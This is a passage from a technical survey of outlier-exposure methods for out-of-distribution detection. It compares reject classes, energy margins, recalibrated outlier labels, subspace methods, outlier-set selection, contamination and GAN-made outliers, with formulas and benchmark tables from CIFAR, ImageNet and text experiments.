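OE also makes a classifier's confidence match its accuracy more closely when some inputs are OOD. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of ID and OOD images and counted every prediction on an OOD image as an error. For CIFAR-10, OE reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 19.4 to 9.3 percentage points. They had already tuned the softmax temperature of both classifiers, with and without OE, to reduce that gap.

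### A reject class

A builder can add a class $K+1$ that means "none of these" and label every outlier with it, instead of training for an undecided output. The outlier loss becomes $-\log p_{K+1}(x')$. At the optimum, the classifier assigns probability $1-r(x)$ to the new class and $r(x)P(k \mid x)$ to each known class $k$.

The builder can then score an input by $1-p_{K+1}(x)$, which estimates $r(x)$, or by the highest probability among the known classes, $r(x)\max_k P(k \mid x)$, which also takes class confidence into account. For example, given a donkey that resembles none of the training outliers, the network might assign 2% to the reject class, 55% to horse and 43% to dog. The first score would be 0.98, high enough to pass for an ordinary ID image, but the second would be only 0.55.

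Hendrycks and colleagues tried a reject class and found it less competitive than OE. Bitterwolf and colleagues got nearly equal results from the two methods once they used the second score. They trained on OpenImages, a large set of web photographs, and used the same architecture for each method. They computed FPR95 with ID data as the positive class, so their figures are not comparable with the 2018 figures above. The table shows their results with CIFAR-10 as ID data, along with results for the energy method described below.

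| Training and score | Mean FPR95 | FPR95 on CIFAR-100 images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 53.0% | 60.4% | 95.2% |
| OE, MSP | 15.2% | 54.1% | 95.1% |
| Reject class, $1-p_{K+1}$ | 18.8% | 72.0% | 95.2% |
| Reject class, highest known class | 16.5% | 55.2% | 95.2% |
| Energy margins, energy | 18.6% | 65.6% | 94.1% |

All four ways of using outliers cut the mean error by about two thirds, mainly because errors on noise and indoor scenes fell to or near zero. On CIFAR-100 images, the two scores that include class confidence did slightly better than ordinary training, and the two that do not did worse. When CIFAR-100 was the ID dataset, the methods trained on outliers accepted between 84.5% and 93.9% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 80.6% for ordinary training. Outlier training can therefore make a detector worse on near-OOD inputs even when its average improves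 greatly.

Over five combinations of ID data and outlier set, the mean FPR95 was 19.5% for OE and 19.6% for a reject class with the second score, so the choice between them hardly matters on these benchmarks. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the second score as the safest option for an unknown situation. One reason follows from the formula for OE's optimum. If an ID image could equally belong to any of the classes, its MSP after OE is $1/K$ whatever $r$ is, the same as for a certain outlier. The reject-class score is $r/K$, which still separates the image from the outlier.

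They also tested a network with $K$ ordinary outputs and one separate output that estimates $r$. Training these together worked better than training two networks. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the combined score's mean FPR95 from 41.9% to 33.1%. This design is useful when there are many unlabelled ID images, because the extra output can learn from them, which OE cannot do directly. It outperformed OE when only 10% of the ID images had labels.

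### Energy margins

Liu and colleagues train the overall level of the logits, which OE leaves free. Their method adds to the ordinary ID loss a penalty on energy, $E$, with one limit for ID images and another for outliers:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]$$

The weight on this penalty was 0.1 in their experiments. An ID image is penalized if its energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$, and an outlier if its energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$. The made-up horse and truck from earlier have energies of −8.01 and −4.01 and the same MSP of 0.991. With $m_{\text{in}}=-10$ and $m_{\text{out}}=-2$, their penalties are 3.96 and 4.04. Training lowers the horse's energy and raises the truck's until both penalties are zero.

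Lowering all the truck's logits by about 2 would satisfy its limit and leave the output at 99% "horse". Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that, at the method's optimum, the class probabilities are those of an ordinary classifier and only the energy carries information about outliers. The energy equals $r\,m_{\text{in}} + (1-r)\,m_{\text{out}}$ when ID images and outliers have suitable weights in the loss, so it ranks inputs exactly as $r$ does. Anyone who deploys such a model has to pass on the energy score as well as the class probabilities, because a program that reads only the probabilities can't use what the model learned about outliers.

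The limits need tuning. Liu and colleagues chose one from values between −3 and −7 and the other from values between −15 and −27. Their text assigns the higher range to $m_{\text{in}}$, which must be a mistake, since the loss is meant to give ID images the lower energy. They also tried a single margin on the difference between ID and outlier energies, but the energies themselves then drifted during training.

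In their comparison, which treats in-distribution (ID) inputs as positive, energy fine-tuning had an average FPR95 of 3.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.5% for OE, and 47.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 58.1%. Its AUROC was higher by 0.6 and 3.3 points, respectively. CIFAR-100 classification error was 24.0% before fine-tuning, 24.3% after OE and 24.6% after energy fine-tuning.

Bitterwolf and colleagues did not reproduce this advantage with OpenImages as the outlier set. Energy fine-tuning did slightly worse than OE on both CIFAR datasets and cut CIFAR-100 accuracy from 77.2% to 73.5%. They fine-tuned with energy for ten epochs, and other limits or a longer run might have improved the result. Some of the original gain may also come from the score, because Liu and colleagues scored the OE model with MSP and their own model with energy. Wan and colleagues later scored the same OE models both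 ways on CIFAR-100, and switching to energy, which takes an afternoon to try on an existing OE model, raised far-OOD AUROC from 81.4% to 84.1%.

Other researchers have applied a margin to MSP. In *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024), the training keeps the OE loss and compares every ID image in a batch with every outlier. With $a_i$ and $b_j$ for the MSP of ID image $i$ and outlier $j$, and $N$ images of each kind, the added penalty is

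$$\max\Big(0,\; m - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max(0,\,a_i-b_j)^2\Big)$$

The formula sums over $N^2$ pairs but divides by only $N$. Tamang and colleagues used 128 images of each kind and tried margins up to 0.9. Even at the largest margin, the penalty disappears once the ID images score about 0.08 above the outliers. It therefore discourages outliers from scoring as high as ID images but does little to widen the gap further.

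### Recalibrated outlier labels

Wan and colleagues object to the uniform target itself. If the ID classes are cat, dog and truck, a school bus looks far more like a truck than a cat, but OE trains the network to give all three the same probability. They call this over-softening. Their method, AOE, replaces the uniform target with a flattened copy of the network's own prediction:

$$q_k(x') = \frac{e^{f_k(x')/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x')/T}}$$

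The temperature $T$ is a trainable number between 1 and 10, and higher values give a flatter target. Writing $u$ for the uniform distribution and $D$ for a measure of the difference between two distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the outlier loss is

$$D(q, u) + D(p, q)$$

The first term pushes the target towards uniform, and the second pushes the network's output towards the target. For the truck predicted as (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), a temperature of 2 gives a target of (0.68, 0.16, 0.16). With that target fixed, the logit gradients of the second term are 0.22, −0.11 and −0.11, about two fifths as large as under OE. The detector does not use $T$ after training, so running AOE takes no more compute than running OE.

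The theoretical case for AOE is weaker than its results. Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit on the average MSP of ID images minus that of outliers:

$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_i}} - g(\mu_o) - \frac{g(\mu_o)\,[1-g(\mu_o)]}{2}\,v_o^2 + R, \qquad g(\mu)=\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-\mu}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\mu_o$ are the average gaps between the two largest logits for ID images and outliers, $v_o^2$ is the variance of the outlier gap, and $R$ is a remainder. If the other quantities stay the same, the upper limit on the separation is highest when the outputs on outliers are exactly uniform. With ten classes, reducing $\mu_o$ from 2 to 0 lowers $g$ from 0.45 to 0.10 and the factor in front of the variance from 0.12 to 0.05. This contradicts their interpretation of the formula as a trade-off, in which shrinking the outlier gap helps at first but the variance term reduces the separation if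 the gap shrinks too far. An upper limit also does not determine the separation that a trained network achieves.

AOE's outlier loss is also zero only for a uniform output, so AOE changes how strongly training pushes the classifier toward uniform outputs on outliers, but not the target itself. A more plausible reason for its success is that a weaker push does less damage to features that ID images need, such as those shared by trucks and buses. On ImageNet-200, AOE kept accuracy at 86.5% while OE reduced it from 86.4% to 85.8%, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

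Wan and colleagues tested the methods under the OpenOOD benchmark's protocol. Their FPR95 does not follow the benchmark's definition, so the table uses AUROC. T2FNorm changes how the classifier trains but uses no outliers, and AOE is the version that trains $T$ and the network together.

| Near-OOD / far-OOD AUROC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 |
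| T2FNorm | 92.8 / 97.0 | 79.8 / 82.7 | 82.7 / 93.4 |
| OE | 94.8 / 96.0 | 88.3 / 81.4 | 84.5 / 88.2 |
| Reject class (OCL) | 94.8 / 96.7 | 88.9 / 83.7 | 84.2 / 89.8 |
| AOE | 95.6 / 97.0 | 88.3 / 86.0 | 85.6 / 89.2 |

AOE did at least as well as OE in every column. Its largest gain, in AUROC on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, shrank from 4.6 points to 0.8 when Wan and colleagues switched from ResNet-18 to WideResNet, another standard image network. Training ResNet-18 with random soft labels, which carry no information about what an outlier resembles, raised the same AUROC from 81.4% to 84.1%. More than half of AOE's gain on ResNet-18 thus came from avoiding the uniform target. Wan and colleagues expect little benefit when the outliers are far from every ID class, since the recalibrated targets are then nearly uniform.

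Comparing the outlier methods with T2FNorm is more useful for deciding whether to collect outliers than comparing them with each other. On far-OOD inputs, T2FNorm matched AOE on CIFAR-10 and beat every outlier method on ImageNet-200, where OE did worse than plain MSP. The outliers helped most on near-OOD inputs for the CIFAR datasets, but that test favours them because the outliers and some of the near-OOD images came from different classes of Tiny ImageNet.

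### Separate feature subspaces

The methods described so far train the network's outputs. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents RecOE, which trains the layer before the outputs, where the network represents each image as a long vector of features. The idea comes from principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which a set of vectors varies most. RecOE learns one set of $k$ directions for ID images and another for outliers, then tests which set describes a new image better.

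The method scales each feature vector to length 1 and subtracts the average vector of the group in question, giving $z$. If the columns of the matrix $U$ are the $k$ directions, all perpendicular and of length 1, then $UU^{\top}z$ is the closest approximation to $z$ that those directions allow. The reconstruction error is what remains:

$$E(x) = \|z - UU^{\top}z\|^2$$

Write $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ for the errors with the ID and outlier directions. Alongside the classification loss, training minimises the following:

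- $E_{\text{in}}$ on ID images and $E_{\text{out}}$ on outliers, so that each set of directions fits its own group.
- $\max(0, m - E_{\text{out}})$ on ID images and $\max(0, m - E_{\text{in}})$ on outliers, so that each set fits the other group badly, up to a margin $m$.
- $\|U_{\text{in}}^{\top}U_{\text{out}}\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of that matrix, which is zero when the two sets of directions are perpendicular to each other.

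The network's weights change along with the directions, so the features become easier to separate. The detector's score is $E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}}$, which is high for ID inputs.

Suppose there are only three features, the ID direction is the first axis, the outlier direction is the second, and both averages are zero. An image with features (0.8, 0.6, 0) has an ID error of 0.36 and an outlier error of 0.64, so its score, the outlier error minus the ID error, is 0.28. An image with features of about (0.1, 0.2, 0.97) is far from both directions, with errors of 0.99 and 0.96 and a score of −0.03. Its ID error alone would mark it as very unusual, but the outlier error is almost as large, so the score is close to zero. The detector still rejects this image if ordinary ID images score well above zero. If the threshold has to be near zero to keep 95% of ID images, the detector is most likely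 to wrongly accept images unlike anything in either training set.

Shen and colleagues report that RecOE gives better detection than recent baselines on several benchmarks and needs only a little extra storage, for two matrices. The equivalence results of Bitterwolf and colleagues do not cover this kind of score, so they are no reason to expect its advantage to disappear under equal training. Unlike OE and a reject class, however, RecOE still depends on the outlier set after training, because it compares every new image with directions learned from the outliers.

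## Choosing and cleaning the outlier set

Changing the training objective usually changes a detector's results by a few points, but the choice of outliers can determine whether the training works at all. In early experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding Gaussian noise to ID images. The classifier quickly memorised the look of the noise and detected new kinds of OOD input no better than before. The same loss worked well once they used varied photographs from the web as outliers.

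### Where outliers come from

For the CIFAR and house-number classifiers, the outlier photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, with every picture that also appears in CIFAR removed. These photographs are only 32 pixels wide, which is too coarse for the Tiny ImageNet and Places365 classifiers. For those, Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and removed the 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet to keep the training outliers separate from the test images. The text classifiers used single sentences from Wikipedia as outliers. All of these collections already existed, so the main work was filtering them.

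The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images at MIT took it offline in 2020, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported slurs among its labels and offensive pictures among its images. The creators asked researchers to delete their copies and did not try to repair the collection, because it had too many images, all too small to inspect reliably. A common replacement is 300K Random Images, which *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (Fukuda and Aizawa, 2024) describes as a subset of the withdrawn collection. Other researchers shrink ImageNet images to CIFAR's size, as Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) did in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*. Older CIFAR results that used the full collection are therefore hard to reproduce exactly, and newer ones often use different outliers.

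The choice between broad outlier collections does not always matter much. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia sentences with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, mean AUROC for a film-review classifier rose from 89.3% to 90.1%.

### Size and diversity

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from only some of CIFAR-100's classes. The image counts below are based on CIFAR-100's 500 training images per class. AUPR here treats OOD inputs as the positive class.

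| Outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier | Images available | Mean AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 5,000 | 78.5% |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 15,000 | 85.1% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 25,000 | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 80 million, about 1% used | 90.5% |

Classes beyond the fiftieth barely helped. The number of images rises with the number of classes, so this test alone can't separate the effect of size from that of diversity. Two other results from Hendrycks and colleagues help separate them. Shrinking the sample drawn from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset to 50,000 images made almost no difference to detection. CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training images, but using it as the outlier set for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved on plain MSP.

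They attribute the second result to a lack of diversity. That can't be the whole explanation, because ten outlier classes raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUPR by 19 points. More likely, an outlier set has to be diverse relative to the ID data. Ten classes of animals and vehicles add little for a classifier already trained on 100 classes, many of them animals and vehicles.

Yao and colleagues tested the effects of the outlier set's size and diversity separately, with CIFAR-100 as ID data. When they reduced the number of outliers but kept all 1,000 ImageNet classes, results stayed fairly stable. When they fixed the number of outliers at a tenth of the full set and drew them from fewer classes, every method they tried performed clearly worse.

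They also give a theoretical reason. Let $H_{\text{aux}}$ be the set of detectors that make the fewest possible errors on the ID data and the training outliers, and let $h^*$ be a detector that is best on the inputs met in use. Their upper limit on a trained detector's error includes the term

$$\sup_{h \in H_{\text{aux}}} \Pr\big[h(x) \neq h^*(x)\big]$$

This is the worst result in use among detectors that look equally good in training. In the earlier one-dimensional example with outliers around 4, a rule could accept −6 without doing worse in training. Adding outliers around −6 would remove such rules from $H_{\text{aux}}$. Enlarging the outlier set can only remove candidates, so it can't make the worst case worse.

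The theorem doesn't show how much a new class of outliers will help. It also assumes that the larger set contains the smaller one and that neither contains any ID inputs, which is rarely true of images from the web.

### When a few outliers are enough

For some tasks, a small outlier set is enough. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) extended earlier tests by Ruff and colleagues in which a single class counts as normal. On the same 30 ImageNet classes, an ordinary binary classifier needed about 256 random outliers to beat a competing method that reached a mean AUROC of 91.6% without any.

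A search for the best and worst single outlier used AUROC on the test set to choose the images, so someone building a detector without OOD examples cannot repeat it. On ten ImageNet classes, the ordinary classifier's AUROC was 75.5% with the best image and 26.3% with the worst. A compact classifier, which accepts only inputs near a centre, reached 79.3% with its best image, about the same as with 32 random ones. The compact design is the safer choice with so few outliers, but the ordinary classifier overtook it at 8 random outliers on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on ImageNet.

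How far these small numbers carry over depends on the task:

| Task | Effect of the number of outliers |
|---|---|
| One class of everyday photographs | A few hundred random photographs are enough for strong results |
| Many classes that together count as normal | Needs more outliers than the one-class task |
| Textures | More random photographs change little; AUROC stays near 73% |
| Defects in manufactured parts | More random photographs change little; AUROC is 66–70%, against about 99% for the best specialised method |
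| Handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing | The compact classifier does well with one outlier, but the ordinary one needs many |

An OOD detector for a classifier with 100 classes is most like the second task, so 256 outlier images may not be enough. Collecting more of the same photographs does not help with detecting defects, since pictures of cats and trucks reveal little about what a scratched screw looks like.

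The benefit of an outlier set also depends on pre-training. It is largest where the pre-training is weak, provided that the outliers suit the task. Liznerski and colleagues had CLIP compare each image with "a photo of something" and with the name of the normal class. This gave an AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 with no training images, and fine-tuning on normal images and outliers raised it to 99.6%. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 90.2% to 94.6% on textures. On handwritten digits, where CLIP does poorly on its own, fine-tuning with handwritten letters as outliers raised it from 59.0% to 96.0%.

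### How close the outliers should be

The outliers used to train a detector do not have to resemble the OOD inputs it will later receive. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with photographs of natural scenes as outliers, and its false alarm rate when catching 95% of icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. However, icons and emojis are easy far-OOD inputs for this classifier.

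Near-OOD inputs are more demanding, as two classifiers trained on outliers from ImageNet-22K show. For the Tiny ImageNet classifier, the false alarm rate on images from 800 other ImageNet classes dropped from 67.3% to 11.6%. For the Places365 classifier, as the earlier results showed, the rate on unseen kinds of scene did not fall. This is probably because ImageNet-22K consists mostly of pictures of objects, which help a classifier separate objects from scenes but do little to teach it how a new kind of scene differs from the 365 it was trained on.

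A network can also learn shortcuts when the outliers are too far from the ID data. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when Hendrycks and colleagues processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the ID text. Without this step, the network could tell the two sources apart by superficial cues. For example, if every ID question is in lower case and every outlier begins with a capital letter, a network can reduce its outlier loss to almost nothing by checking the first character.

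Choosing only close outliers has drawbacks. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the classifier, it became better at detecting the hardest anomalies but slightly worse at detecting noise. Close outliers may also be a poor choice when very few outliers are available. In the search by Liznerski and colleagues, images with colours like those of the normal class appeared more often among the worst single outliers. A training set with thousands of outliers should therefore include both close and distant ones, while a set of ten should favour variety.

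### Mining hard outliers and mixing new ones

A large outlier set contains many images that the classifier already rejects, so it learns almost nothing from them. In each epoch, ATOM scores a large random pool of candidates with the current model and trains on those that score as most similar to ID data. NTOM is ATOM without the extra training on deliberately altered images. POEM keeps a range of plausible boundaries between ID and outlier features, draws one at random, and trains on the outliers closest to it. Because the boundary is drawn at random, POEM selects outliers from different parts of the set, whereas a fixed ranking would keep selecting the same images.

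Other methods make a narrow set go further by altering its images. MixOE blends outliers with ID images, so that the classifier learns a gradual change from confident to uncertain outputs. DivOE modifies outliers to make them more informative. DiverseMix, the method of Yao and colleagues, blends pairs of outliers:

$$\hat{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\hat{s}_i\alpha,\ \hat{s}_j\alpha)$$

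Here $\lambda$ is a blending proportion, not the loss weight of earlier formulas, and $\alpha$ controls how much it varies. The weights $\hat{s}_i$ and $\hat{s}_j$ come from a softmax over the two images' negative energies, so the image that looks more like ID data gets the larger weight. If the negative energies are 6 and 4 and the softmax temperature is 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the first image contributes 88% of the blend on average. The classifier then trains on the blends with the energy-margin loss.

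Yao and colleagues compared these methods on one network, with shrunken ImageNet pictures as outliers. Their FPR95 treats ID inputs as positive.

| Method | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 9.7% | 19.5% | 74.3% |
| Energy margins | 4.6% | 19.3% | 72.4% |
| NTOM | 4.0% | 18.8% | 74.5% |
| POEM | 2.5% | 15.1% | 73.4% |
| MixOE | 14.5% | 27.7% | 75.2% |
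| DivOE | 11.4% | 18.9% | 74.1% |
| diverseMix | 1.9% | 8.5% | 74.6% |

POEM also trains with energy margins, so the fair comparison is with the second row. Compared with that row, POEM's choice of outliers removed about 45% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and about 20% on CIFAR-100. MixOE did worse than plain OE on detection but had the best accuracy.

In a separate test of diverseMix on CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 16.3% without blending, 12.6% with blending in random proportions, and 8.5% with the adaptive weights. Changing the outliers' colours, which leaves their content the same, gave 24.4%. The gain therefore seems to come from new combinations of content.

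All six test sets behind these figures are far-OOD, with images of house numbers, textures and scenes. The results on ImageNet-200, with the other 800 ImageNet classes as outliers, are less impressive. DiverseMix had a far-OOD FPR95 of 48.6%, compared with 55.0% for OE and 54.5% for plain MSP. On near-OOD inputs it scored 59.8%, slightly worse than OE at 59.1%, and MixOE scored 68.4%. Yao and colleagues suspect that blended images stand in for far-OOD data, which fits these numbers. Their theoretical guarantee for blending is also weaker than it looks, because they assume only that a blend of two outlier classes belongs to neither of them, while the guarantee also needs the blend to lie outside every ID class.

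### ID images in the outlier set

A set of images from the web will usually contain some of the classifier's own classes. If "horse" is one of them, OE trains the classifier to give a low-confidence output for some pictures of horses, while the ID loss trains it to classify others as "horse".

The formula for OE's optimum shows what this should do. Suppose a share $c$ of the outlier set consists of ordinary ID images. The probability $r(x)$ that an input is ID becomes

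$$r(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda c + \lambda(1-c)\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{out}}$ is the density of the clean outliers and $\lambda$ is again the loss weight. Its value still depends only on the ratio of the two densities, and it still falls as outliers become relatively more common. With unlimited data and a perfectly trained network, contamination would therefore lower the confidence on ID images without changing how $r$ ranks inputs. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and ten classes, the MSP of a clear ID image would be 0.96 if 10% of the set were ID images and 0.71 if 95% were. Clean outliers far from the ID data would stay at 0.10 in both cases.

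Contamination does more harm in real training. If only 5% of the outlier set is clean, a batch of 128 contains about six real outliers. Each ID image in the batch also affects the update more than a real outlier does, because the outlier loss penalises confidence and the classifier is more confident about ID images.

Fukuda and Aizawa measured how much in-distribution images in the outlier pool harm detection by moving half of CIFAR's training images into the pool and varying their share of each batch. The table gives the mean FPR95 over six far-OOD test sets, as CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100. The same network trained without outliers and scored by energy had a mean FPR95 of 33.4% on CIFAR-10 and 74.7% on CIFAR-100.

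| Clean share of the outlier set | OE | WOODS | Taylor OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.1 / 82.3 | 17.8 / 65.9 | 11.4 / 61.3 |
| 10% | 16.8 / 78.0 | 11.9 / 59.9 | 8.7 / 50.9 |
| 50% | 6.6 / 57.8 | 5.8 / 48.0 | 5.2 / 42.8 |
| 90% | 4.6 / 50.5 | 4.6 / 45.5 | 4.5 / 42.1 |
| 100% | 4.3 / 50.1 | 4.4 / 47.8 | 4.3 / 41.5 |

When 10% of the images in the outlier set were ID, plain OE lost less than half a point on either dataset, so removing every ID image is a poor use of time. But a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with a set that was 90% ID did worse than one trained without outliers.

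WOODS treats the mixture as unlabelled. It trains the detector to reject as much of the mixture as possible while limiting how many known ID images the detector rejects and how many classification errors it makes. The ID images in the mixture resemble the known ones, so these limits stop the detector from rejecting them.

Taylor OE changes the outlier loss itself. The ordinary loss averages $-\log p$ over the classes, and this logarithm has the series

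$$-\log p = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^n}{n}$$

Fukuda and Aizawa keep only the first $t$ terms. (Their paper prints $n!$ instead of $n$, which must be a slip, since the sum would then barely depend on $t$.) For an outlier, the shortened loss stays close to the original as long as no class has a tiny probability. When the classifier is almost certain about an image, the original loss grows without limit as the other classes' probabilities approach zero, but the shortened loss levels off and stops affecting training.

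With three classes and $t = 30$, a truck with outputs of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has a gradient of 0.57 on its largest logit under OE and 0.44 under Taylor OE. A clear photograph of a horse, included in the outlier set by mistake and with outputs of (0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001), has a gradient of 0.67 under OE and 0.002 under Taylor OE. Training with Taylor OE therefore keeps lowering the model's confidence on the truck but has almost no effect on the horse.

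The method can't distinguish a hidden ID image from an OOD image that the classifier gets badly wrong. If the truck's output were as extreme as the horse's, Taylor OE would ignore it too, even though a builder would want to correct that mistake. $t$ is also hard to choose because the best value varies. In CIFAR-10 tests, it was 20 when 10% of the set was clean and 30 when half was, whereas for CIFAR-100 it was 300, the highest value tried. Taylor OE beat OE by almost nine points on CIFAR-100 even with a perfectly clean set, so part of its advantage doesn't come from handling contamination.

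Mining selects the outliers that look most like ID data, so in a contaminated set it also selects the ID images. Fukuda and Aizawa tested outlier resampling on a set that was half contaminated. On CIFAR-100, it raised OE's FPR95 from 54.6% to 55.0% and lowered Taylor OE's from 45.5% to 44.7%. Before mining a set, a builder should clean it or switch to a loss that tolerates ID images.

### Sorting an unlabelled mixture

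The hidden ID images in that experiment came from the same dataset as the known ones. In practice, they are more likely to be images of the same classes from other sources. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this harder case, using CIFAR images as the labelled data and Tiny ImageNet, which includes some of the same classes, as the unlabelled set. The test images are sorted into ID and OOD by content, so a detector that has only learned to recognise CIFAR's style will reject many images it should accept.

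Here plain OE made detection worse. With ID inputs again treated as positive, its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 50.5%, compared with 46.0% for ordinary training without the unlabelled set.

Two earlier methods, UDG and ET-OOD, group all the images into clusters. If one known class makes up enough of a cluster, they give that label to the cluster's unlabelled images, and they use all the remaining unlabelled images as outliers. Early in training the clusters are poor, so many images end up on the wrong side and mislead the next round. Predictive Sample Assignment allows a third outcome:

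1. Train on the labelled images alone for 30 epochs, then record their negative energies.
2. Accept an unlabelled image as ID if its negative energy is above the 90th percentile of the labelled images, and give it the class that the model predicts.
3. Use it as an outlier if its negative energy is below the 30th percentile, or the 10th for CIFAR-100.
4. Ignore every image in between, and repeat the sorting in each epoch.
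5. Train the network again with the final selection.

An additional loss pulls the features of each class together and treats all the selected outliers as one more class. With MSP as the score, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 36.2% for UDG, 22.8% for ET-OOD and 13.1% for the new method. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 75.5%, 76.9% and 60.4%. When Peng and colleagues removed the ignored group and classed every image as either in-distribution or an outlier, the new method's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 worsened to 20.5%. Its classification accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 94.2% for ordinary training.

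The advantage over ET-OOD shrank to about two points on CIFAR-10 and three and a half on CIFAR-100 when the score was energy instead of MSP. The results also depend on the percentile thresholds. Outlier thresholds between the 10th and 50th percentiles all gave 13% to 16% on CIFAR-10, but the 1st percentile gave 34.9%, presumably because it left too few outliers. Lowering the ID threshold to the 60th percentile while keeping the outlier threshold at the 10th gave 85.3%, far worse than using no unlabelled images at all. The method avoids cleaning by hand, but a builder still needs some labelled OOD images to confirm that the thresholds suit the data.

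### Text with few outliers

Sometimes a large and varied outlier set does not exist. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) give the examples of translation from a language with few speakers and recordings of faulty machines, which are scarce because machines seldom break down. Their detector for language models can train on ID text alone and use outliers as they become available.

A language model represents a text as one vector per token, a word or piece of a word. Detectors often average these vectors, which can hide what is unusual. If ID texts have two tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and OOD texts have them at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both kinds average to (0, 0). AP-OOD learns a weighted average that gives more weight to informative tokens, and measures the squared distance $d^2$ between a text and the ID training texts after this weighting. For $N$ ID texts and $N'$ outliers,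 the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N+N'}\Big[\sum_{\text{ID}} d^2 \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{outliers}} \log\big(1-e^{-d^2}\big)\Big]$$

The first sum alone has a trivial solution in which every distance is zero, which Deep SVDD can also reach. Without outliers, AP-OOD needs an additional term to prevent this. With outliers, the second sum prevents it, because it becomes infinite if any outlier has a distance of zero. One outlier is enough to rule out the trivial solution, but determining a good detector takes many more.

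For a model that summarises BBC news, the ID-only version cut mean FPR95 on four other kinds of text to 4.7%, from 27.8% with the best earlier method, which leaves little room for outliers to improve it. On English–French translation, it cut mean FPR95 only from 77.1% to 70.4%, so even a small outlier set would be worth collecting for that task.

### Checks on a candidate set

A builder can find most of the problems above before starting a long training run. The checks below need a trained classifier, the candidate set and a few hours of looking at images.

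- Look at 300 random candidates and count those that belong to an ID class. If there are 30, the true share is probably between 7% and 14%, a level at which plain OE lost little in the CIFAR tests. At half or more, use a method made for mixtures.
- Sort the candidates by the classifier's confidence and look at the top few hundred. Hidden ID images collect there, and deleting them by hand is cheap. A random sample can miss contamination that affects only one class, which could ruin detection for that class while barely changing the average.
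- Take pictures of ID classes from the same source as the outliers and run them through the trained detector. If it rejects many more of them than of the held-out ID images, it has learned to recognise the source. Matching the resolution, cropping and file compression of the two sets may fix this.
- Leave out whole groups of outliers, such as all the furniture, and train on the rest. A detector that rejects new pictures of the groups it trained on but accepts the furniture needs more kinds of outlier.
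- Train with a quarter, half and all of the set. If the results on the left-out groups are level, more images of the same kinds will not help.
- Test near-OOD inputs separately, and compare the result with the same classifier before outlier training, because a good average can hide a failure on them.

Before training starts, researchers have to remove any candidate images that also appear in the final test. If the test is meant to measure detection of unknown classes, they also have to remove other images of the test's OOD classes.

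## Making outliers instead of collecting them

Making outliers from the ID images avoids the need to filter a web collection or remove differences in resolution or compression. However, the classifier may learn to recognise traces of the process that made the outliers, as it did in 2018 with the noisy copies of ID images. Some methods need only the ID data, while others use an image generator trained on a huge external collection.

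### Images from a GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a GAN alongside the classifier. Write $D(x')$ for the discriminator's probability that a generated image $x'$ is real, $p(x')$ for the classifier's output and $u$ for the uniform distribution. The generator minimises the average of

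$$\log\big(1-D(x')\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(u \,\|\, p(x')\big)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta$ is a weight. The first term rewards images that resemble ID data, and the second rewards images on which the classifier is undecided. Together they should produce images near the borders between classes. The classifier minimises its ordinary loss plus the same KL term, which differs from OE's outlier loss only by a constant.

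Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method with its published code. On CIFAR-10, plain MSP had a false alarm rate of 32.3% when catching 95% of OOD images. Training with GAN samples raised the rate to 37.3%, and adding OE with real photographs to the GAN-trained classifier lowered it to 11.8%.

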